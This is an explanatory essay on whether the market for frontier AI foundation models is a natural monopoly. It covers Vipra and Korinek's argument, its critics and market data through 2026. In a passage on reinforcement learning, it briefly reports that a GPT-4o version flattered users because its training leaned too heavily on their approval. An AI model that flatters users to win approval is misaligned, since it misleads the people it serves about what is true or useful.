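# Vipra and Korinek on natural monopoly in the market for foundation models

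## What did Vipra and Korinek claim, and what is a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms. Railways, electricity grids and telephone networks are the usual examples, and governments have often regulated their prices and service. In September 2023 Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, while less capable models stay competitive. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Vipra held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published their study as a working paper. Brookings receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, which all have a stake in the question. It disclosed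 this support in the paper and stated that no donation had influenced the findings.

The 2023 paper is about foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. A developer first "pretrains" the model, which accounts for most of the cost. Adapting it to a particular job, or "fine-tuning" it, needs less data, less time and far less computing power. A hospital, for instance, could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4 on its own treatment records. The natural monopoly claim concerns only frontier models, the most capable foundation models available at a given time.

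### The market in 2023 and the Google memo

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the middle of that year the company led in both technology and customers. Google's PaLM 2 came close to GPT-4 in capability, and Anthropic, a smaller company with funding from Google's parent Alphabet, offered Claude 2. Meta gave its LLaMA 2 models away, but freely available models lagged behind the best commercial ones. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) put ChatGPT at 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models at 30%, and Google at 7%.

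At least one Google engineer thought that nobody could keep such a lead. Luke Sernau, whom Fortune (2023) named as the author, circulated a memo inside the company in early April 2023, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A "moat" is investors' slang for a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. Sernau pointed to what had happened since Meta's first LLaMA model leaked to the public in March. Within weeks, university groups and hobbyists had turned it into working chatbots, one for $300 and another for $100. In a test, people preferred the $100 model to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau wrote that the barrier to entry for training and experimentation had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". When they published the memo, Patel and Ahmad said that they disagreed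 with it and that it was one employee's opinion.

Vipra and Korinek disputed the memo's argument too, citing later research which found that small models trained on the outputs of large ones copied them well on ordinary questions but lacked their breadth and depth. The memo's prices of $100 and $300 also covered fine-tuning a model that Meta had already pretrained at its own expense, so they are little help in estimating the cost of building a frontier model from scratch. Sernau's partial answer was that cheap improvements to small models would accumulate until retraining a giant one was no longer worth the money. The disagreement is therefore about whether customers will keep paying for abilities that only the largest training runs produce. Vipra and Korinek assumed that they would. They did accept one of the memo's points, that trade secrets may protect a company less than control of the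 tools and developers around its models.

### Fixed costs and the two-firm test

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells. For a foundation model, it is mainly the cost of the computing power, data and skilled staff needed for training, which was an estimated $100 million or more for GPT-4. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, in this case answering one more request. When fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low, the average cost per unit falls as output rises, which economists call economies of scale. Economies of scope arise when one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms can. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a language model that can both plan holidays and find errors in computer code, with one round of pretraining serving both uses.

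The formal test for a natural monopoly compares total costs. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q, and divide Q between two firms that make Q1 and Q2. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every such division,

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where Q = Q1 + Q2.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) set out this condition in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay arguing against the thesis. Economists call a cost function that meets this condition "subadditive".

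Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each unit of output then costs $1 to serve. One firm can supply a billion units for $2 billion, or $2 a unit. If two firms split the market evenly, each spends $1 billion on training and $500 million on serving, for a combined $3 billion, or $3 a unit. The extra $1 billion pays for a second training run that doesn't increase output.

The same sum looks different in a bigger market.

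| Units supplied | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 10 billion | $11 billion | $12 billion | 9% |
| 100 billion | $101 billion | $102 billion | 1% |

With these costs, the market passes the test at every size, but the waste in the last row hardly matters. This is why Goldstein and Salib insist that a fixed cost means little unless it is compared with demand. They add that high fixed costs and low marginal costs do not guarantee a natural monopoly. In their example, once a ping-pong ball factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The AI equivalent would be a developer whose cost per request rises as it runs short of chips or electricity.

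Passing the test also doesn't settle how many firms there will be. If the two firms in the example split sales of the billion units equally at $4 each, each takes in $2 billion, spends $1.5 billion and stays in business, although a single firm could supply all the units for $1 billion less than the two spend together. If they instead undercut each other until the price reaches $1, neither recovers any of its training cost, and one of them will probably leave eventually. The number of firms that survive depends on the size of the market and how hard the firms compete, as well as on the cost function.

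The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied this idea to AI before Vipra and Korinek did. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, published in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he argued that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies. The most likely cases were those with especially high development and computation costs and especially strong network effects, meaning that a product improves as more people use it. Narechania concluded that public regulation like that of railways and telephones might suit them. He also conceded, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, that the fixed costs of software are small compared with those of a power plant and a grid, so competition wastes less. Vipra and Korinek wrote about much more expensive software and gave network effects a minor role.

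### Two meanings of "contestable"

If one firm is the cheapest supplier, it may overcharge. William Baumol and colleagues developed a theory of when it cannot. Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, define a perfectly contestable market as one in which entry and exit cost nothing, so a firm can leave at any time and recover all the money it put in. In such a market, the threat of entry is enough to hold even a monopolist to an ordinary rate of return. If the monopolist charges $3 for something that costs $2 to supply, a newcomer can offer $2.90, take the customers, and withdraw without loss when the price falls.

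Training costs rule this out for frontier models. A developer that gives up can resell its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on computing time, and an outdated model sells for little. Economists call such spending a sunk cost. In the example above, the established firm can respond to an entrant by cutting its price to just over $1, which still covers the cost of each request, and the entrant then never earns back its billion dollars. An investor who foresees this may not enter. Baumol and Lee say an entrant could get round the problem by signing contracts with customers before the incumbent can retaliate. They also report that economists disagree about whether small sunk costs do much harm to contestability, but the cost of training a frontier model is large.

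When Vipra and Korinek ask regulators to keep the market contestable, they use the term more loosely than Baumol does, to mean that new firms should be able to enter easily enough to keep existing ones in check. They accept that no regulator can remove the need for enormous computing resources, but they think regulators can stop incumbents from adding obstacles of their own, for example by selling below cost to drive rivals out. In the November 2024 version, Korinek and Vipra cite the rapid rise of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as evidence of how contestable the frontier is for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". In Baumol's theory, that required spending is the problem, because a market that only the very rich can enter, and only by risking money they cannot get back, may leave established firms a good deal of room to raise prices.

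### What the thesis predicts

Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers at the frontier. Behind it they expected intense competition, because older or smaller models need less computing power and more engineers know how to build them. The few leading firms might be able to set the price of the best models, while the rest competed for customers who can manage with less capable ones. Their argument rests on what they call their central assumption, that the output of frontier models is already economically useful and will become more so. If models take over more kinds of work, the market could grow to cover the whole economy, and control of it would matter far more than control of an ordinary industry. They therefore proposed using antitrust action to keep the frontier open and regulating the leading firms like public utilities.

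Vipra and Korinek's wording varies more than this outline suggests. In the abstract they write of a "tendency towards natural monopoly". Later they predict "a small number of players", and in their recommendations they accept that the market may well be large enough for more than one firm. These statements are compatible, as the case of two firms selling at $4 shows. But they make the thesis hard to refute, because it would fit either a single supplier or three or four labs in fierce competition. Vipra and Korinek come closest to applying the two-firm test in a footnote, where they remark that a single producer would be efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs, but would also have substantial market power.

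Vipra and Korinek base their case on the general shape of the costs, supported by a few published figures for training and an account of how scarce the inputs are. They did not estimate a cost function. They found the cost of answering requests at commercial scale hard to analyse, and could not tell whether OpenAI's prices in June 2023 covered its costs. Without knowing the cost of answering requests and the volume of demand, nobody can work out whether a second frontier developer would raise the industry's costs by 50% or by 1%. Their argument gives a good reason to expect the market to tend towards fewer firms, but it does not show how strong that tendency is.

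Vipra and Korinek's wording grew more cautious over time. They revised *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* for an April 2024 meeting of the journal *Economic Policy*, replacing "natural monopoly" in the abstract with a "tendency towards concentration" (Vipra and Korinek, 2024). That autumn, when rivals had caught up with GPT-4, they reissued it as a working paper under a new title, *Concentrating Intelligence*. When the journal published *Concentrating intelligence* in 2025, the abstract mentioned natural monopoly again, but only as something that economies of scale and scope "may create" in the future (Korinek and Vipra, 2025).

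## Why would the market for the most capable models concentrate?

Vipra and Korinek's case starts with the cost of training. Besides the estimate of $100 million for GPT-4, they cite a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. They warn that most estimates count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. They did not expect costs at that level to deter entry for long, but they thought the cost of building larger future models would be a serious barrier. AI researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, that predict how much a model improves when trained with more computing power, or "compute". Each further improvement takes a large increase in compute, so a company that joins the frontier late must spend more than the leaders did when they began.

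In their November 2024 revision, Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on compute for frontier models had grown by a factor of 3.09 a year. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. At that growth rate, the compute for a frontier model would cost about $12 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra mention trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, slightly sooner than their growth rate implies. They warn against extrapolating too far, since no sector can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

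Using one model across many industries also makes it harder for small companies to enter the market. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and ten industries use it equally, so that each in effect pays $100 million. A company that builds a model only for law firms must match the general model's quality for less than $100 million, or charge more. This favours the general model's supplier, but does not let it take over every industry. Vipra and Korinek point out that a shoe manufacturer gets the most from a model fine-tuned on its own records, which the developer doesn't have.

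### Scarce inputs and early leads

Even companies with enough money may be unable to buy enough chips, because few firms can design or make the most advanced ones. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia, an American chip designer, controlled 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. New factories are expensive and need highly specialised equipment, so supply responds slowly when demand jumps. High profits and government subsidies should eventually bring in more suppliers. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described the market for foundation models as dynamic over the previous three years but listed hardware and data among the concentrated parts of the industry.

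Data is a barrier mainly because some of it is private. Google, Meta and other large technology companies hold emails, videos, searches and posts that a newcomer cannot collect. Public text has also become harder to gather. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A latecomer may therefore have to buy what the first developers took for free. Developers can instead generate artificial text, or let a model learn in a simulation or by playing against itself, but these methods use more compute, so a developer short of data needs more chips to help make up for it.

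Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a working paper of March 2025, argues that data does not currently keep developers out, because they can find it openly or buy it. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the economic literature, concludes that market power will depend heavily on whether firms can trade data. If the owners of private data will sell it, its price adds to the cost of entry, but if they refuse, even a well-funded entrant can't buy it.

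Talent is also scarce, because it takes years to learn how to build a frontier model and the people who know how mostly work for the leaders. They want to work where compute is plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Vipra and Korinek's evidence for this is rather weak. They rely partly on a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents found it very difficult to hire AI data scientists, but the survey covered organisations in general, and a bank's trouble hiring a data scientist is little evidence about the supply of people who can train a frontier model. Scarce employees can also leave and found a rival, as the former OpenAI staff who started Anthropic did.

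Trade secrets became a barrier only recently. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI was the first to turn it into a commercial success. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding even the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and Google withheld similar details of PaLM 2. A newcomer that cannot read how the leaders solved a problem has to find out by experiment and pay for the experiments that fail.

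An early lead helps a company secure chips, staff and data before others want them. But Vipra and Korinek did not think such a lead would last by itself. They drew on research that links how long early leads last to how fast the technology and the market are changing. In 2023 they judged that the market was growing quickly, while much of the apparent technical progress came from turning existing research into products. In those conditions, a leader would have to keep spending on products, marketing and distribution to stay ahead. They soon seemed to have underestimated the pace of technical progress, and in the revision they described capabilities as rising far more rapidly than those of earlier digital platforms.

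Vipra and Korinek called network effects "relatively minor" beside economies of scale. Conversations with users can supply training data, and tutorials tend to cover the most popular model. But one person gains little from another's decision to use ChatGPT, whereas a social network is useless without other members.

### The race between training cost and market size

By late 2024 many companies were competing at the frontier, but Korinek and Vipra argued that the market might still concentrate through tipping, in which a market with several rivals comes to be dominated by one firm or very few. Many digital platforms went through this. A first mover attracted a rush of competitors, who lost money for years in the hope of outlasting one another. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. On this account, fierce competition today is not evidence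 that the market will avoid monopoly. This is a fair reading of the history, but it doesn't indicate when to expect the shake-out.

Rising training costs could bring it about. As the investment needed for a frontier model grows, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not predict which will grow faster. An invented example shows what is at stake. Let M be the yearly margin that all frontier developers share, meaning their revenue minus the cost of answering requests, and let F be the fixed cost that each must cover every year to stay at the frontier. If n firms are to live off their own earnings, together they need at least n × F, so

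n ≤ M/F.

At most six firms can survive if M is $60 billion and F is $10 billion. If F triples to $30 billion while M doubles to $120 billion, the limit falls to four. If M instead quadruples to $240 billion with F at $30 billion, the limit rises to eight.

These figures are upper bounds, because the calculation assumes that firms share the margin equally and that M stays the same however many compete. If one firm takes half of the original $60 billion, the other half supports only three more, making four in all. Extra competitors also push prices down, which shrinks M. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra noted that, according to many observers, prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. In that case M is close to zero and no firm recovers F. Investors or a rich parent company can keep more firms in business for as long as they are willing to lose money.

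Developers also partly choose the fixed cost of training, F. A larger market, M, gives each of them a reason to spend more on training to win it, so F may rise as M grows. The market could then become very large and still have room for only a few firms.

### User inertia and data feedback

Korinek and Vipra think inertia makes it far harder for a competitor to attract users away from a firm that is already ahead. They also note that flat monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to several chatbots at once. Inertia can also grow with use. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of a smart thermostat that learns a household's preferences. The longer the household keeps the thermostat, the more the household loses by switching to a new one. A chatbot that adapts to its user would have the same effect.

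Data feedback works across users. A popular model generates more conversations, its developer trains on them, and the improved model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this effect real but say that such data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite Gans's result that data feedback can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to additional data fall fast enough. Another million conversations may then improve the laggard's model a great deal but the leader's hardly at all. Because the laggard gains more from each new customer, it can afford a bigger discount to win one.

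Hagiu and Wright reach a related conclusion in a model of two firms that compete on price year after year. Each firm's product improves with the number of customers it has already served, up to a ceiling. Suppose this learning adds $5 a year to the product's value for each customer after one year of sales and $10 after two, and nothing more after that. Suppose also that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. An incumbent at the ceiling starts with a $10 advantage over a newcomer with no customers. If the newcomer wins the market, the gap shrinks to $5 in the second year and then disappears, so in today's money it is worth

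$10 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50.

A permanent advantage of $1.45 a year is also worth $14.50 today. In the model, a newcomer whose product is better in other ways by at least $1.45 a year therefore takes the whole market, selling below cost at first if necessary. A newcomer without that advantage can still win if it learns faster than the incumbent or keeps learning for longer. If the two firms differ only in their past sales, the incumbent wins.

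Firms in this model have no fixed costs and can finance any early loss. A newcomer at the AI frontier must pay for training, and that cost may stop it even where data would not. Hagiu and Wright add in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less.

### The intelligence feedback loop

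Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that had no equivalent in digital platforms. Foundation models can write code and do other work involved in building new ones, so a lab with better internal models can develop its next model faster than its rivals can, and its lead grows. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek only touched on this possibility when discussing first-mover advantages. A year later they thought the loop was already contributing to the pace of progress, and cited Google's announcement that AI was producing more than a quarter of the company's new code.

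Suppose AI tools make the leader's researchers 50% faster and a rival's 25% faster. After a year, the leader has done eighteen months of work at the old pace and the rival fifteen, so the lead has grown by three months of work. Whether customers would notice depends on how much three months of work still achieves. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that the leader pulls away only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. At the extreme, a model that could improve itself without human help might leave every competitor behind and create a large monopoly.

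The loop also depends on the leader's tools staying better than its rivals'. A lab that sells access to its best model lets other labs' programmers use it too, so the advantage comes from models it has not yet released or keeps to itself. Faster programming also helps less if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. We can't tell from Google's figure how strong the loop is, because it measures a quarter of the code rather than of the research. But the loop could be the most important part of the argument, because it would turn a small lead into a large one without any help from customers.

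### The case against natural monopoly

Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of RAND, an American policy research organisation, made a separate assessment in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). They described how developers produce foundation models, adapted general criteria for a natural monopoly to that process, and applied them to the market at the time. They considered only pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Goldstein and Salib say that this work and Vipra and Korinek's came before two changes that undermine the case for natural monopoly.

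The first change is that developers can now imitate the most capable models cheaply. Goldstein and Salib accept that the world's best model is enormously expensive to train, but argue that an equally good one costs far less six months later. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose V3 model outperformed GPT-4 for a small fraction of the training cost. They expect this pattern to continue for two reasons. The first is that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. They write that railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. The second is that small gains in performance require large increases in compute, so a developer can save a great deal by accepting slightly lower performance.

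Their halving rate can be combined with the threefold yearly growth in frontier spending that Korinek and Vipra report. If a frontier model costs $10 billion today, the frontier model of six months ago cost about $5.7 billion, and better methods have since cut the cost of matching it to about $3.4 billion. Matching the frontier model of a year ago costs about $1.1 billion. Following is much cheaper than leading, as Goldstein and Salib say. But the cost of staying six months behind also triples every year, so the number of followers may shrink as well.

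Goldstein and Salib also think training costs are small relative to the market. They put the training of GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of answering ChatGPT requests at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. With those figures, a second developer would raise total costs by 17%, from $6 billion to $7 billion. They acknowledge in a footnote that frontier companies lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses mostly to spending on research, development and growth. But research that a company must repeat every year to stay at the frontier is also a fixed cost. If the yearly fixed cost were $5 billion instead of $1 billion, a second developer would raise total costs by 50%.

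The second change concerns user data. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Progress therefore depends on how many good problems and virtual environments engineers can build. Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data is close to irrelevant and that too much of it can do harm. OpenAI, for example, had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users because its training relied too heavily on their approval.

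This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to concentrate as social media did. Narechania, writing alone and later with the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman, relied partly on that comparison, and Goldstein and Salib argued mainly against them. It is a weaker objection to Vipra and Korinek, who had called network effects minor from the start. Building environments also takes skilled engineers and compute, so the change may remove one barrier to entry while raising two others.

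Goldstein and Salib's point about differentiation may be harder to answer. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another is better at mathematics. If customers want different things, several firms can survive even if one firm could supply everyone more cheaply.

Cheap followers are also consistent with Vipra and Korinek's account, since they predicted strong competition behind the frontier. As with the Google memo, the dispute is over whether buyers will pay for the best models, even when their lead lasts only a few months. A developer that spends $10 billion on a model and stays ahead for six months has to recover most of that money before the followers arrive, so it must earn nearly $20 billion a year above the cost of answering requests during that time. Goldstein and Salib doubt that developers can charge high prices for long, because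 they can do so only for tasks that no freely available model can yet do. But six months could be worth a great deal to a drug company racing a competitor to a patent, even if a shop that wants its customer emails answered can wait. And if the intelligence feedback loop is strong, a developer's best use of its lead may be to speed up its own work on the next model, which it can do whether or not any customer pays.

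## What has happened to the market since 2023?

GPT-4's lead lasted about a year. By September 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. They relied on the LMSYS leaderboard, where two models answer the same request and a person picks the better answer. Scores work as in chess. If model A is d points ahead of model B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

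OpenAI's best model had 1316 points, Google's 1300, xAI's 1294, Anthropic's 1270 and Meta's 1266. By this formula, OpenAI's model would beat Meta's 57% of the time and would beat the original GPT-4, which had 1186 points, about 68% of the time. xAI reached third place only 17 months after its founding.

Spending on generative AI was far more concentrated, with 69% going to OpenAI and Microsoft at the end of 2023. But that figure is about nine months older than the ranking and dates from when few rivals had caught up, so we can't use it to judge whether customers stayed with OpenAI once they had equally good alternatives.

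Competition had already pushed prices down. In less than 18 months, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% and more than tripled its speed. When a Google model took first place on the leaderboard, OpenAI released an update within a week and regained it. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. They suspected that rising training costs had helped push three smaller developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, into deals with larger companies.

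### More developers and lower prices

No wider shake-out followed. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index, which counts a better model at an unchanged price as a price cut, fell by nearly 80%, or roughly half each year.

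Customers' bills may not have fallen as much as prices. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and AI agents that carry out long tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price of a token falls by 80% but the agent uses twenty times as many, the task costs four times as much.

The OECD also reports that the number of developers on the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from 2 to 8 in three years. This frontier consists of the models that perform best for their price, with performance measured by a weighted index of standard tests. It differs from the frontier in Vipra and Korinek's argument, as an example with four hypothetical models shows.

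| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the OECD's frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $10 | Yes |
| B | 88 | $12 | No, because A is better and cheaper |
| C | 60 | $1 | Yes |
| D | 40 | $0.10 | Yes |

The OECD's frontier includes D, the least capable of the four models, but not B, the second most capable. So eight developers could share this frontier even if one of them made all the most capable models. The increase is good evidence of competition on value for money, which Vipra and Korinek expected among less capable models, but weak evidence about the top of the market. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" (dominated by a few firms), although models usually stay on the frontier for only a few months.

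In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied which AI models software developers and firms use. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The data exclude ChatGPT and other consumer chatbots, and OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon.

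The number of companies with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. By December, 75 of them offered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and only 10 sold closed ones, the same number as in April. Entry was therefore rapid among companies that could build on models others had published, but it had stopped among those that had to train and sell their own.

The lowest price for GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. The OECD's price index fell much less because it covers the whole market, not just the cheapest way to buy a fixed and increasingly outdated level of quality. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores.

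Demirer and colleagues' data also support Vipra and Korinek's central assumption that customers will pay for better models. Any given level of quality became much cheaper in 2025, but the average price paid per token hardly changed because customers moved to more capable models. Few customers bought the very best, however. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the study's intelligence index, while 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those used for translation scored 0.32.

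### Who has the customers?

The leading provider on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just above 40% by midyear, and xAI took customers from both after it released a cheap, fast coding model in August. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. This much turnover suggests that the market had not tipped.

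At any one time, though, the largest developer had between 25% and 50% of use, and use was more concentrated within individual tasks than across the whole market. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored close to 8,000. Different developers led in different tasks, which fits Goldstein and Salib's argument that varied tastes can keep several firms in business. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the model drew almost all its use from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and hardly any from OpenAI's or Google's models.

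The evidence on inertia is mixed. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their requests to a single model. These firms can replace their main model when a better one appears, and the turnover on OpenRouter suggests that many customers do. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its customers are probably less attached to one supplier than most people who use a chatbot.

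Shares of tokens can also differ greatly from shares of revenue. Open-weight models rose from about 25% of tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. If a quarter of tokens sell at a tenth of the price of the rest, they bring in about 3% of the revenue. Open-weight models can therefore hold down the price of using models for ordinary work while closed developers collect nearly all the revenue.

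How much closed developers can charge depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind theirs. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, 16 months after the original GPT-4, was well ahead of it on the leaderboard. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed ones.

### Market size and the cost of training

To support several frontier developers, the market must keep pace with the cost of training. It has grown fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for spending on generative AI in 2023. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview, the analyst Azeem Azhar puts it at $110 billion for the year to June 2026, excluding China. Using a broader measure, the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that private firms expected to invest $2,068 per employee in AI in 2026, up from $1,358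 in 2025. The 2026 figure comes to about $280 billion across the American private sector.

Taken at face value, the first two estimates imply that spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with the threefold growth in training costs that Korinek and Vipra reported. The comparison is rough because the estimates use different methods and customers' spending differs from developers' margins. Azhar's total also includes purchases from companies such as Cursor, which makes coding software and pays for other developers' models.

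Price cuts alone are unlikely to keep spending on foundation models growing. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a supplier of an open-weight model lowers its price by 10%, it sells about 11% more tokens. Some of those extra sales come from other suppliers, so if every supplier cut prices by 10%, the total number of tokens sold would rise by less than that. In the short run, a general fall in prices therefore probably reduces total spending, and growth has to come from better models and new uses.

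The cost of training may also have grown less than Korinek and Vipra expected. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

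A rough calculation turns this limit into money. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is plausible for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Then 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost roughly $140 million. Extending Korinek and Vipra's growth rate from Google's $130 million model of 2023 gives $3.8 billion for a frontier model in 2026, more than twenty times as much.

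Anthropic's most capable models may have cost more. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed the limit. The calculation also leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the research behind the better algorithms, so Anthropic may have saved on the final training run only by spending more elsewhere.

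A newcomer may not be able to train as cheaply either. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and he acknowledged that disclosing its figures hurt it competitively. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, the rate Goldstein and Salib give, a company whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much. The $140 million training run would cost that company about $1.1 billion.

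Even a company that knows the best methods may gain little from them on a small budget. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help only when training runs are large. In his invented example, one technique increases efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Such improvements favour companies that already have a lot of computing power.

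These points suggest that the price of a single training run is no longer the main barrier to entry, at least for models just behind the best. The harder problem for a newcomer is acquiring the methods and enough chips to test and improve them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### How large is the leader's advantage?

The best public models do not show one lab's lead widening as models became better at research, which should have happened if the intelligence feedback loop strongly favoured that lab. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so five points amount to about three months of progress at the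 recent pace. Roughly a week after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with it.

The race may be close because the loop is weak or because several labs benefit from it equally. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and linked the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. An early 2026 forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that AI had made research engineers about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If two labs are equally close to the frontier and speed up by the same factor, neither pulls ahead, but both may pull ahead of companies with weaker tools.

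Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report. OpenAI also had an unreleased model that month. The gap between these internal models matters more for the feedback loop than the public scores do.

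Outsiders have little evidence on this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks a competitor could gain from knowing how it works, which supports Vipra and Korinek's claim that secrecy has become a barrier to entry.

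Restricted releases could turn a technical lead into a commercial one. Anthropic initially offered its Mythos models only to selected companies, citing cybersecurity. The OECD warns that such arrangements can give the chosen companies an unfair advantage and make it harder for them to switch suppliers later.

### Chips and cloud computing

Model developers compete with one another but depend on a few suppliers. According to figures that the OECD cites for 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors and the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing. These shares predate most of the recent investment, which is also concentrated. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. That is six times Azhar's estimate of spending on generative AI, although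 the equipment will last several years and also serves other businesses.

The business of running models is easier to enter than the business of making the chips they run on. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies on OpenRouter that ran models for customers in December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. Most of the new ones ran open-weight models, and at least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely available. Closed models were usually available from one or two suppliers at identical prices.

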